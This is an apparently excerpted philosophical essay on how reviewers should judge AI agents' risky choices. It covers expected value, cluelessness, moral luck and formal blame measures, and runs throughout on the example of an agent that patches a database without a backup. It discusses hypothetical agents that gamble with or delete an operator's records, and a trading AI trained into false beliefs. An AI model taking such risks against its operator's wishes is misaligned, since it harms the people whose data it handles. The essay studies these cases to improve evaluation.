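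Reviewers can assess whether an AI system chooses well without settling what "wrong" means, because they are assessing its procedure for choosing, and philosophers on both sides mostly agree about that. An objectivist of the kind Feldman describes agrees that Jill should choose by a procedure that selects the safe drug. Graham's remarks about blame suggest that she would deserve blame for gambling, even if she happened to pick the cure.

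### Effects that nobody can foresee

In 2000 James Lenman raised a problem that goes beyond cases like Jill's. The effects of an action continue for centuries, and nobody can foresee most of them. One reason is that tiny changes in people's days alter which children they conceive, and so who eventually exists. If whether an action is right depends on all its consequences, we seem to have no idea which actions are right.

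Feldman describes a doctor who prescribes aspirin. The patient loses the bottle and takes a different painkiller, and by morning he feels so much better that he and his wife conceive a child, who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. On the objectivist view, the prescription was a terrible mistake.

Objectivists can reply that ignorance of what is right doesn't show that nothing is right. In *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, Dorsey (2012) compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. We may be unable to prove that there are tables and chairs, but few people conclude from this that there aren't any. In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) notes that the problem potentially threatens ethical views other than consequentialism too. This is presumably because most of them give consequences some weight.

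Objectivists may face a deeper difficulty. Only the action the agent took has any consequences, so to call it the best or the worst option, we have to compare it with what *would* have happened if the agent had done something else. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that there is always a fact about this. There clearly is one in the database example, at least in the short run, since a backup would have saved the records. It is less clear that there is one when an agent has upset a customer with an email it could have worded in many other ways.

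People who judge by expected value have a more direct answer to Lenman. If we have no reason to think one option's unforeseeable effects will be better than another's, those effects add nothing to the expected difference between the two options. The forum post *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, which shares its title with Lenman's article, calls this the obvious response.

Unforeseeable effects can cancel out in expectation without canceling out in fact. Suppose an action has 10,000 tiny side effects, each equally likely to do 1 unit of good or 1 unit of harm. The expected total is zero, but the actual total will typically be about 100 units of net good or net harm. That could easily outweigh the effects the agent knew about, so a verdict based on the actual outcome could depend almost entirely on effects unrelated to the agent's reasons.

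It is harder to justify treating unknown effects as balancing out. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that this principle has no independent defence, but argues that without it we would have to abandon practical rationality altogether. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, accepts that the principle deals with the simple cases, but thinks a harder problem remains where we have specific reasons to suspect that an action will have systematic indirect effects and can't tell how those reasons balance. So judging by expected value solves much of Lenman's problem but not all of it.

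In practice, reviewers who judge by results count the damage known at the time of the review, so the verdict depends on the date. Suppose the operator has to rebuild the lost records, and a year later the rebuilding exposes a fraud worth 2,000 units. The loss of 500 units has become a net gain of 1,500, before counting the work of rebuilding. An evaluator applying the actual-outcome standard would have to withdraw the finding of fault, despite having learned nothing new about how the agent made its choice.

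### The expected-value formula

The expected-outcome standard can be written as a formula. Suppose that an action *a* has possible outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on up to Oₙ. Its expected value is:

EV(*a*) = Pr(O₁ | *a*) × V(O₁) + Pr(O₂ | *a*) × V(O₂) + … + Pr(Oₙ | *a*) × V(Oₙ)

Here Pr(O₁ | *a*) is the probability that the first outcome occurs if the agent does *a*, and V(O₁) is the value of that outcome. Under this standard, the agent should choose an action whose expected value is at least as high as that of any alternative.

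Feldman warns that the term "expected value" is slightly misleading, because an action's expected value is not the value anyone expects to get. In Parfit's example, an action has a 50% chance of saving 20 people and a 20% chance of killing 5. Its expected value in lives saved is (0.5 × 20) − (0.2 × 5) = 9, but it cannot save exactly nine people.

The formula takes probabilities and values as inputs, and it doesn't tell us where to get either of them.

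### Whose probabilities count?

Mason lists three things that could come either from the agent or from a more objective source: beliefs about the situation, probabilities, and values. For probabilities, the choice is between the belief-relative and evidence-relative versions of the standard.

Zimmerman takes the evidence-relative view, judging an action by the degree of belief that the agent's evidence warrants rather than the degree the agent actually has. Parfit agrees that unreasonable beliefs cannot justify an action. Jackson goes by the agent's actual beliefs, although Mason finds it unclear whether Jackson would also go by the agent's own probabilities.

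The belief-relative version is attractive because agents can only act on the beliefs they have. Telling a poor reasoner to do what a good reasoner would do doesn't help, and it may seem unfair to hold people responsible for failing to follow an instruction they couldn't follow. But Zimmerman argues that a fully subjective view is absurd, because it implies that people can always discover their obligations just by looking into their own minds, that someone with no beliefs about what is best has no obligations, and that even Hitler acted rightly if he believed he did. Mason adds that such a view gives little guidance, since a person who asks what to do because they don't know what is right learns nothing from being told to do whatever they think is right.

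Now suppose the database agent believes that *p* is 0.00001, but the evidence it has read, a log of recent crashes, supports 0.01. It skips the backup, which would have used 1 unit.

- Using the agent's own probability, the expected loss from skipping is 0.005 units, so skipping was right.
- Using the probability its evidence supported, the expected loss is 5 units, so skipping was wrong, and worse than a backup by 4 units.

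Neither verdict depends on whether the records survive. The next table compares this case with the other combinations of belief and evidence. The agent skips the backup in every row.

| Agent believes | Evidence supports | Belief-relative verdict | Evidence-relative verdict | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00001 | Right | Right | Nothing |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | Right | Wrong | The estimate |
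| 0.01 | 0.01 | Wrong | Wrong | The choice |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | Wrong | Right | Both, but the errors cancel out |

The agent in the last row thought it was taking a gamble that its operator would not want, and it went ahead. Skipping happened to be sensible given the evidence, so an evaluator who looked only at the evidence would pass the agent.

I think a reviewer needs both versions, because they detect different faults. The evidence-relative verdict matters most for judging an agent's competence, since it picks up bad estimates. To tell whether the agent is misaligned, the belief-relative verdict is more informative, because an agent's aims show up in what it does given what it believes. An agent that underestimates a risk by mistake may still be trying to protect the records. The exception is an agent whose training rewarded it for underestimating risks, like the stock-trading AI that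 came to believe its trades were legitimate.

To look for misalignment, a reviewer should take the probabilities from the system but the values from the people it serves. Suppose an agent knows that *p* is 0.01 but values the records at only 50 units. It calculates an expected loss of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 units, which is less than the 1 unit for a backup, so it skips the backup. If we used its own values as well as its own probabilities, we would find no fault, even though undervaluing the records is the sort of mismatch that makes a system misaligned.

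Both versions are easier to apply than they look. Trajectories rarely contain a number like 0.00001, but a backup is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.002, so the reviewer only has to work out whether the agent's belief and its evidence each put *p* above or below 0.002. If an agent wrote that a crash was "quite possible" and carried on without a backup, that would probably be enough for the reviewer to decide.

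Mason prefers a version of prospectivism that uses the beliefs a *reasonable* agent would have in the circumstances. She doesn't require full rationality, partly because that is too much to ask and partly because a fully rational agent would never have got into some of the situations that real agents face. Her view is therefore close to the reasonable-agent standard, which must also specify when an agent should look for more evidence.

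### One patch or a hundred thousand?

An agent that follows the expected-value formula is *risk neutral*. It considers a 50% chance of losing 2 units exactly as bad as a certain loss of 1. Many people are *risk averse*, meaning they will accept a lower expected value to avoid the worst results. For example, someone might prefer a certain £100 to a 50% chance of £300, even though the gamble is worth £150 on average.

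The formula can account for some of this. The first £100 may do a person more good than the next £200, in which case the values we put into the formula should not be proportional to the money. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, focuses instead on what she calls pure risk aversion, where someone values every unit equally and still prefers the safer option. She imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A risk-neutral centre always chooses the second, because the expected number of people saved is 1.5 rather than 1. It would do the same if the chance of saving three were only 34%, since the expected number would still be 1.02. Thoma thinks many people would choose to save one person for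 certain, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral.

But insisting on the certain rescue seems unreasonable if someone has to settle 100 such choices at once. Always choosing it saves 100 people, while always taking the 50% chance saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

Thoma's other case is a self-driving car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. A driver might well stay in lane to rule out two deaths. But over 100,000 such choices, always staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while always changing lanes kills 200. The chance that always changing lanes kills more than 250 is only about 0.7%.

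The right attitude to risk seems to depend on whose decision it is. An artificial agent decides on behalf of humans, but it is often unclear which ones. Thoma calls this the *moral proxy problem*. The agent might stand in for a "low-level" agent, such as the individual user, who faces one choice, or for a "high-level" agent, such as a designer or regulator, who in effect decides thousands of cases together.

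The database agent faces the same problem. Suppose *p* is 0.001. The expected loss from skipping a backup is 0.5 units, so the expected-outcome standard favours skipping. An operator with a single database might still prefer to give up 1 unit and be safe, which seems reasonable. But for a developer whose agents apply 100,000 patches, always backing up uses 100,000 units, while never backing up loses about 50,000 on average. If the patches are independent of one another, the total loss from skipping will almost always fall between about 35,000 and 65,000 units, so skipping is practically certain to lose fewer units than backing up.

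However, Thoma assumes that the choices are independent, which is a big assumption for many copies of the same AI model. Suppose the rare state comes from a software update that reaches every database at once. The expected loss from never backing up is still 50,000 units, but now there is a 0.1% chance of losing 50 million and a 99.9% chance of losing nothing. Repetition no longer makes the result predictable, so a developer could reasonably be as cautious as the single operator. The number of repetitions also matters. If the risky rescue has only a 34% chance of success, then even after 100 rescues there is close to an even chance of having saved fewer people than the safe policy would have.

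The policy view also does not account for who bears the loss. With independent patches, about 100 operators lose all their records so that the others can save 1 unit each. Thoma notes that expected-value reasoning is generally insensitive to how risks are distributed, but she mostly sets this aside to focus on risk aversion.

She thinks every solution has serious drawbacks. One argument for the individual perspective is that users are closer to the harm, since they decide whether to deploy the agent and often have to watch what happens and live with it. People also reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept, so it makes sense to let them decide, perhaps with an adjustable risk setting. A designer who doesn't know a user's attitude could adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. But a designer who does this for self-driving cars will almost certainly cause more deaths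 overall, and has to ignore that. The policy perspective avoids those deaths, but it gives companies or governments control over choices that individuals used to make for themselves, and the agents will sometimes do things that even thoughtful users would reject.

This affects whether an agent is judged misaligned, as well as how it should be designed. An agent that skips the backup at *p* = 0.001 does what a risk-neutral developer would want but a cautious operator would not. Whether it is misaligned therefore depends on which of them it was serving. The developer and the operator need to settle that before the agent starts work. If they haven't, a reviewer who faults the agent for taking the risk is holding it to a preference that nobody gave it.

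## Does bad luck make an agent more blameworthy?

Two people can agree about which choice was right and still disagree about how much blame the agent deserves once they know the result. Most of us blame a careless driver who kills a child far more than one who is just as careless but gets home safely. Yet we also tend to think it unfair to blame people for what they can't control, and neither driver controls whether a child runs into the road. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this conflict famous in two articles in the 1970s, and philosophers still disagree about how to resolve it.

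### Two careless drivers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines the *control principle* as the claim that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess depends on factors under their control. It follows that we should not assess two people differently if the only differences between them are beyond their control. The principle fits many ordinary reactions. For example, if a woman steps on your toes, you will probably stop blaming her once you learn that someone pushed her.

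In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs out and this negligence contributes to the child's death, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he has only slight negligence to blame himself for, although he was equally negligent in both cases.

Nagel denies that the harsher verdict is only a passing reaction to bad news, because we can work out the verdict before we know the outcome. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while hurrying back upstairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it hasn't.

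Nagel says that in cases of negligence, overall culpability seems to correspond to the agent's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. This can't be exactly right, since a negligent driver who harms no one would then deserve no blame, and Nagel thinks he deserves a little. But it implies that an agent with no fault gets no blame, however bad the outcome. Nagel likewise says that a driver who is entirely without fault will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. So even if bad luck adds to blame, it would do so only for the agent that ignored the crash log, and not for the one that read a clean log, patched the database and lost the records.

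Nagel is less sure about big gambles. If the American Revolution had failed and led to worse repression, he thinks its leaders would have had to blame themselves for their part in what their compatriots suffered, even though the attempt was noble. A reasonable risk might then become blameworthy because it failed. But he admits that here too it seems rational to judge the decision only by the probabilities at the time.

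### Agent-regret

In Williams's best-known example, from an essay reproduced by The Information Philosopher, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. People will rightly try to comfort him by moving him towards the spectator's point of view, but they would have some doubts about a driver who adopted it too easily. Williams calls the driver's feeling *agent-regret*. A person can feel it only about their own past actions, and may express it by trying to make amends.

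Agent-regret is different from guilt, so people who reject moral luck can appeal to it. Perhaps the unlucky careless driver should feel much worse than the lucky one without being any more to blame.

Williams wanted to show that luck can also affect whether a choice is justified. He imagines a painter, loosely modelled on Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art. Nobody can know beforehand whether he will succeed, and Williams claims that only success could justify his choice. The reason for a failure matters too. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stopped him from painting again, he would never find out whether he had been wrong, whereas turning out to be a bad painter would prove him wrong.

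According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Williams uses such cases to argue that either moral value is sometimes a matter of luck or it is not the supreme kind of value. Nagel replies that success may determine how the painter feels about his life without justifying him to others, in which case his feelings need not be moral ones.

### Four kinds of luck

Nagel argues that results are only one of four places where luck gets in:

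- *Resultant luck* is luck in how an action turns out, such as whether a child runs in front of the car.
- *Circumstantial luck* is luck in the situations a person faces. A man who became a concentration camp officer might have led a harmless life if he had left Germany for Argentina in 1930.
- *Constitutive luck* is luck in the kind of person one is, including one's inclinations, capacities and temperament.
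- *Causal luck* is luck in how earlier events determine what one does. This is essentially the problem of free will, and some philosophers think the other categories already cover it.

Together, these kinds of luck produce a regress. Suppose we apply the control principle to results and blame people only for their choices. Their choices depend on the situations they happen to be in, so perhaps we should blame them only for what they would have chosen in various situations. But that depends on their character, which depends on genes and upbringing. What we can fairly judge eventually shrinks to what Nagel calls "an extensionless point". He thinks that in a sense the problem has no solution.

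Anyone who says that results don't matter therefore has to explain why they stop there, or else accept that nobody deserves blame for anything.

### Equal blame for both drivers

Michael Zimmerman, who defended prospectivism about right action, denies nearly all moral luck. He separates the *scope* of responsibility, meaning what a person is responsible for, from its *degree*, meaning how blameworthy the person is. Only the unlucky driver is responsible for a death, but both drivers are equally blameworthy. Zimmerman applies the control principle only to degree.

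This resolves the case of the drivers, but Zimmerman goes further. Suppose George kills Henry after Henry insults him. Georg would have killed Henrik in the same way, but Georg is deaf and never heard Henrik's insults. Zimmerman thinks Georg is just as blameworthy as George, although there is nothing Georg is responsible *for*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections, including that there may be no fact about what Georg would freely have done, and that it is strange to be blameworthy without being blameworthy for anything. Nathan Hanna adds the case of Jenny, who grew up in an idyllic, isolated society and never developed the traits she would need to resist tyranny. She would collaborate if she lived under something like Nazi rule. Hanna does not find her as culpable as an actual collaborator, and his judgment seems right.

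Enoch and Marmor argue in *The Case Against Moral Luck* that the control principle has so much intuitive support that we would need very strong reasons to give it up, and that defenders of moral luck have not provided them. In later work, Enoch compares moral judgements with judgements of rationality. We can assess a basketball coach's decision about who takes the last shot in a tied game without knowing whether the ball went in. Enoch thinks we have reason to want moral judgements of this kind too, because how well someone acted in the circumstances they faced is a better guide to their future behaviour than a single outcome.

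The legal theorist Andrew Simester also defends equal blame, but without the control principle. According to Lamond's *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck*, Simester thinks the usual argument confuses having no control with having less than total control. A gunman can't rule out that his gun will jam, but if he kills someone, he is culpable for the death because he could have prevented it by choosing not to fire. Simester thinks he is culpable for *more* than a gunman who misses, but not *more culpable*, because blameworthiness depends on how badly someone responded to the reasons against acting, and that is fixed when they act.

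Simester says the same about praise. If Jane sends Keith roses to cheer him up and the florist delivers them to the wrong address, she deserves as much praise as if she had succeeded. Lamond finds this ambiguous. Jane may deserve as much praise as she would if the roses had arrived, since she tried either way, but it is much less clear that she deserves as much as she would for making Keith happier.

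### The case for moral luck

We feel guiltier when we cause harm and resent people more when they harm us. Michael Moore thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy.

Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery weaken this argument. When participants compared two scenarios that differed only in outcome, they tended to judge both agents equally blameworthy. When each participant saw only one scenario, those who read about the worse outcome blamed the agent more, but almost entirely because they thought the agent had been more negligent. So at least some of the reactions Moore relies on may come from misjudging how careless the person was. Someone reviewing a single AI incident is in the same position as the participants who saw one scenario, so it might help them to imagine an identical run that ended well.

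Robert Hartman has a better argument, which uses the regress against people who reject only resultant luck. Three would-be murderers have the same plan and one chance each:

- Sneezy sneezes and can't pull the trigger.
- Off-Target fires, but a bird flies into the path of the bullet.
- Bulls-Eye fires and kills her target.

Hartman says that if circumstantial luck affects blame, Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target. Sneezy resembles Off-Target in the same ways that Off-Target resembles Bulls-Eye, so we should also conclude that Off-Target is less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye.

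The obvious reply to Hartman's argument is that Sneezy and Off-Target seem equally blameworthy. Circumstantial luck is more plausible for the Nazi collaborator and his counterpart in Argentina, but those two differ much more than Sneezy and Off-Target do, since the counterpart never had to decide whether to collaborate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the analogy with Off-Target and Bulls-Eye is much weaker there. Hartman's argument doesn't establish resultant moral luck, but it shows that people can't reject such luck simply by appealing to control.

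Michael Otsuka offers a compromise in which people are blameworthy only if they could have avoided blame entirely, but those who knowingly take a bad risk may deserve more blame if it goes badly. On this view, bad luck can't make a careful driver blameworthy, though it may increase a reckless driver's blame. Zimmerman could answer that the reckless driver who kills is responsible for more, which is already a serious judgment.

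Given the distinction between scope and degree, it seems better to blame the two drivers equally. The distinction lets us say that one driver killed a child, should feel terrible, and owes the family something, without claiming that he was more careless that day than the driver who got home. It doesn't answer Nagel's regress, though.

### Taking responsibility for the result

Susan Wolf thinks that equal blame leaves something out. Suppose the driver who killed the child said he was no more negligent than thousands of other drivers and felt no worse than they did. Even someone who agreed that he was no more to blame would think something was wrong with him. Wolf describes a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences, even when one is not strictly responsible for them. It resembles generosity because it involves being willing to give more than justice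 requires.

Against Wolf, Moore argues that if the driver is right to blame himself more, we have no good reason left to deny moral luck. Darren Domsky argues that Wolf has not explained our reactions, because we want the unlucky driver to blame himself more and we also judge that he is more blameworthy. Wolf can answer Moore by distinguishing what a good person volunteers from what others may demand. Domsky's objection is harder to answer with the virtue Wolf describes alone, although Kneer and Machery's results suggest that some of those judgements are mistakes about negligence.

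### Why do courts punish failed attempts less?

In the United States, people who attempt murder usually receive a lighter punishment than those who succeed. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why a criminal who may be just as dangerous and wicked should benefit from an accident. The Model Penal Code, an influential American model for criminal law, prescribes the same punishment for at least some attempts as for the completed crimes.

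The simplest defence of punishing murder more than attempted murder is that killing is a worse wrong than trying to kill and so deserves more punishment, but this assumes that moral luck exists. Simester would keep the two as separate offences, so that the conviction shows what the person did, but holds that other things being equal the two crimes deserve the same punishment. A third approach is to justify the difference in punishment on grounds unrelated to desert, such as balancing deterrence against privacy. If grounds like these justify it, we can learn little about blame from that difference.

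David Lewis suggested a more surprising defence in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). He imagined a court that makes everyone guilty of attempted murder draw straws, and gives a much harsher sentence to those who draw a short one. Everyone who draws faces the same risk, so in one sense they all receive the same punishment. On Lewis's account, existing practice is a penal lottery of this kind, except that the sentence depends on what happens to the victim instead of on a straw.

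Suppose that murder carries 20 years in prison and attempted murder carries 5. Two gunmen each have a 60% chance of killing their victims, so when they fire, each faces an expected sentence of (0.6 × 20) + (0.4 × 5) = 14 years. If one kills his victim and the other doesn't, the first serves 20 years and the second serves 5, although both faced the same odds of each sentence. A gunman with only a 10% chance of killing faces (0.1 × 20) + (0.9 × 5) = 6.5 years, so the expected punishment rises with the danger to the victim.

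Lewis did not claim that this is enough to make the practice just. One problem is that a determined murderer with poor aim gets better odds than an equally determined one who shoots well. Most people would also object to a court that actually drew straws to decide punishments, and it is not obvious why deciding them by whether the victim dies should be more acceptable.

A developer who trains an agent by penalising it only for actual losses does something similar. If the penalty equals the loss, at *p* = 0.01 skipping backups is worse on average than making them. With enough patches, the agent should learn to make backups, even though the developer never judges whether any patch was careless. With only 100 patches, however, there is about a 37% chance that no records are lost, in which case the agent learns that skipping backups brings no penalty.

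### Luck in an AI system

Nagel wrote about people, and applying his categories to AI systems is an inference that goes beyond him. The closest counterparts seem to be these:

| Kind of luck | For a person | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Resultant | Whether a child runs into the road | How one run ends |
| Circumstantial | Whether the Nazis come to power where one lives | Which tasks, data and tools the system meets |
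| Constitutive | One's temperament and capacities | What training made the system |

Causal luck adds little here, since the system's training and its circumstances already cover most of what determines its behaviour.

A system has no more control over its training than a person has over their genes. If we asked whether it *deserved* blame for losing the records, Nagel's regress would apply in full, and probably with more force than it does to people. But calling a system misaligned can be a diagnosis, a claim that it has a defect that will lead it to act badly in certain situations, and a diagnosis doesn't require that the system deserve blame. A mechanic who finds worn brake pads reports the same fault whether or not the car has hit anyone, even if the pads wore out because the factory made them badly.

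Nagel leaves room for diagnosis without blame. He says that to blame someone is to judge that he is bad, not that he is "a bad thing", and that judgements of the second kind can survive when blame does not. The regress removes from a judgement whatever the agent did not control. A diagnosis does not require control, so the regress does not undermine it.

Diagnosis also offers an answer to Hartman's challenge to draw a principled line. Resultant luck doesn't affect the diagnosis, because whether the database was in its rare state is not a fact about the agent. A bad result can still be evidence of a defect. Constitutive luck can't be set aside, because the reviewer is trying to find out what kind of system training produced. Circumstantial luck affects whether a defect shows up and how much damage it does, but an agent that would gamble with the records still has the defect if it has only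 seen clean logs.

This makes Zimmerman's approach more attractive for AI systems than for people. Many of us hesitate to blame Jenny for what she would have done under a tyranny, but nobody should hesitate to repair an agent just because it hasn't yet met the situation in which it would fail. It is also easier to find out what an agent would have done than what a person would have. We can't send Georg back to hear the insults, but a developer can give copies of the same agent a crash log and count how many skip the backup. If 70 out of 100 do, the developer has a rate rather than a single fact about what the agent "would" do, but a rate is enough for a diagnosis.

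The remaining difficulty is deciding where the system ends. The faulty monitoring tool that reports that the database is healthy is part of the circumstances if we are diagnosing only the AI model. If we are diagnosing the whole system, the tool is part of it, so the system is defective. Both diagnoses can be correct, but only the second implies that the product needs repair.

The word "misaligned" can sound like an accusation, so a reviewer who wants only to diagnose should describe the defect, for example by saying that the agent skips backups when it knows the risk is high. If an AI system could someday deserve blame, the diagnosis would not show whether it did. That would require a separate judgement, to which Nagel's regress would apply.

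### Published work on moral luck and artificial agents

Murray (2017), in *Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents*, argues that we shouldn't call an AI agent's behaviour morally wrong because of factors outside its control. He draws on the Stoics, who thought that only virtue is good and that it is always within a person's control. He therefore wants to judge AI systems by their internal states and by whether they have characteristics corresponding to virtues such as wisdom and temperance. In a footnote, he credits Eric O. Scott with pointing out that a consequentialist could also deal with moral luck by judging an agent over many trials.

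Murray is right to look past the result of one run. But his argument relies on the control principle, and an artificial agent doesn't control how training shaped it. If we apply the principle consistently, judging the agent by its virtues is as unfair as judging it by its results. His proposal works better as advice about diagnosis, where we examine an agent's internal states because they help explain and predict its behavior.

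Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, discuss the luck of the person who deploys an agent. They recommend that, before the agent starts work, this person set out rules, values and conditions under which it should ask for help, then inspect what it did and revise them. The person then relies less on luck in how the agent acts in a particular case, and more on luck in whether the instructions anticipated the considerations that turned out to matter.

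Baum and colleagues hold that such a person owes an explanation for any harm within the scope of their role, even if they did everything right. This is *answerability*, which they distinguish from blame. In their example, an agent that manages a researcher's correspondence sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. The researcher has to answer to the people affected, but she can justify her instructions, or admit that they were inadequate and explain why that was not her fault. If she can do neither, she may be open to blame.

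This resembles Wolf's virtue, except that other people are entitled to demand the explanation. The operator who lost records after a clean log would have to explain why the agent had permission to patch without a backup. She could answer that a backup was not worth making on the evidence available. That might be a complete justification, but she might still feel some of what Williams's lorry driver felt and offer to help rebuild the records.

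## Can responsibility for an unforeseen harm be calculated?

Computer scientists have written formulas for blame, responsibility and harm with AI systems in mind. They are easy to apply once someone has supplied the probabilities, the alternatives and the outcome. But when the two main formulas use the agent's own beliefs, they return zero for any harm to which the agent gave no probability. To get another answer, a reviewer has to enter the probability the agent *ought* to have had, which no formula supplies.

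### Structural causal models

Most of these formulas use a *structural causal model*, which consists of variables and equations that show how some variables depend on others. The database example needs only three variables:

- *S* is 1 if the agent skips the backup and 0 if it makes one.
- *R* is 1 if the database is in its rare state and 0 otherwise.
- *L* is 1 if the operator loses the records for good and 0 otherwise.

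The equation is *L* = *S* × *R*. To find out what would have happened under another action, we change *S*, keep *R* the same, and recalculate *L*. If the agent skipped the backup in the rare state, then *L* = 1. Changing *S* to 0 makes *L* = 0, so the loss depended on skipping the backup.

This simple test can miss causes. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) describe Suzy, who shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy waits to throw his own rock if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but she still broke it. Their definition of causation lets us hold fixed the fact that Billy didn't throw. With that fixed, the bottle would have survived if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her throw is a cause.

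An agent usually doesn't know the value of *R* and may not be sure of the equations either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a probability distribution over the possible situations before the action.

### How much did the action raise the risk?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *degree of blameworthiness* compares what the agent did, *a*, with an alternative, *a*′. In slightly simplified notation, they first calculate how much more likely *a* made the bad outcome φ:

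δ = max(0, Pr(φ | *a*) − Pr(φ | *a*′))

They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost more:

degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − max(c(*a*′) − c(*a*), 0)) / N

Here c is the cost of an action, and N is a number the evaluator chooses, which must be larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less the cost matters. With several alternatives, the degree is the highest figure for any of them. The discount is for cases like Bob's, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom's death was certain if Bob did nothing and impossible if Bob sacrificed himself, so δ = 1, but few people would blame Bob.

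For the database, a backup costs 1 unit and skipping it costs nothing. If N = 10, the discount factor is (10 − 1)/10 = 0.9, so the agent's degree of blameworthiness for losing the records is:

- at *p* = 0.01: (0.01 − 0) × 0.9 = 0.009
- at *p* = 0.00001: (0.00001 − 0) × 0.9 = 0.000009

The careless agent is 1,000 times as blameworthy as the careful one. Neither agent's blameworthiness depends on whether the patch destroyed anything, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner calculate it using only beliefs held before the action. Of every 100 careless patches, the 99 that end well get the same blameworthiness score, 0.009, as the one that doesn't.

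The formula also omits the size of the harm. Suppose the records are worth 5 units instead of 500. At *p* = 0.01 the expected loss is then only 0.05 units, so skipping a backup is sensible, yet the degree of blameworthiness is still 0.009. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame for one particular outcome, and the reviewer has to judge separately how bad that outcome is. The obvious way to include that judgment is to multiply the added probability by the loss, which is the expected-outcome standard again.

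The formula also has no threshold, so the agent gets a positive degree of blameworthiness for skipping the backup at *p* = 0.00001, even though that was the right choice. The same would be true of anyone who takes an avoidable risk. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that other people might use the word "responsible" for what they call "blameworthy".

### Does the harm have to happen?

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, holds that an agent is responsible for an outcome only if two conditions are met:

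- *Causal condition*: the agent's action caused the outcome.
- *Epistemic condition*: the agent believed that some other action would have made the outcome less likely. Alternatively, it believed that another action would have left the outcome equally likely but made it less likely that the agent would be the one to cause it.

Responsibility also requires control, but Beckers assumes that an AI system has control whenever its program is running correctly.

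He measures the *degree* of responsibility by adding two numbers. One is how much the action raised the probability of the outcome. The other is how much it raised the probability that the agent would cause the outcome, multiplied by a weight α that the evaluator chooses. In the database example both increases equal *p*, so the degree is *p* × (1 + α) if the agent loses the records. If nothing is lost, the degree is zero.

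| Probability and result | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness (N = 10) | Beckers's responsibility (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.01, nothing lost | 0.009 | 0 |
| *p* = 0.01, records lost | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| *p* = 0.00001, nothing lost | 0.000009 | 0 |
| *p* = 0.00001, records lost | 0.000009 | 0.000015 |

The difference here is mostly in what the numbers measure, rather than in views about resultant luck. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, blameworthiness is only one part of moral responsibility, and causation is another. An agent that lost nothing didn't cause a loss, so they too wouldn't hold it morally responsible for one. Beckers discusses an assassin whose bullet misses because a faster colleague's shot has already made the victim collapse. He says this assassin is not responsible for the death, but the act is still blameworthy. Both positions are compatible with Zimmerman's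 view that luck affects what people are responsible for but not how blameworthy they are.

Beckers still disagrees with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner about whether an agent can be blameworthy for a loss that never happened. Beckers thinks blame for an outcome requires responsibility for it, while Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula can give a positive degree of blameworthiness even without the loss. Their measure is more useful for diagnosing a system, because a defect is the same whether or not a particular run ends in a loss.

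Beckers's yes-or-no verdict is harsh even on the careful agent. The agent that read a clean log is responsible for losing the records because it knew that a backup would have lowered the risk by one in 100,000. Beckers deliberately leaves the burden of taking the alternative to a future theory of blame, so this verdict alone shouldn't count against the agent.

### Ten agents that delete the same records

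The two accounts differ more when an agent can't prevent the harm. Suppose ten copies of an agent delete the same records at the same moment, each certain that the other nine will do so. If one copy had held back, the operator would still have lost the records, so δ = 1 − 1 = 0. None of the ten is blameworthy by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, but all ten are responsible by Beckers's definition, because each could have avoided being a cause without making the loss more likely. Beckers discusses a firing squad with the same structure and finds it unacceptable that nobody would be responsible for the death.

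Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case, in which Jones votes for Smith in an election but the army would have installed Smith anyway. They think it is reasonable to assign Jones no blame for the result if the army was certain to succeed, but add that nobody could really be certain of this. With the ten agents, a little doubt raises each one's blame only slightly. If each copy thinks that every other copy has an independent 99% chance of deleting the records, the chance that all nine others hold back is 0.01⁹, or one in a billion billion, and each copy's degree of blameworthiness can be no higher than that.

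They give a better answer when they discuss fishermen who together exhaust a fish stock. We can also assess the group as if it were one agent, and its blameworthiness is then close to 1. Assessing the group this way seems especially natural for copies of the same AI model, since the same training produced all of them.

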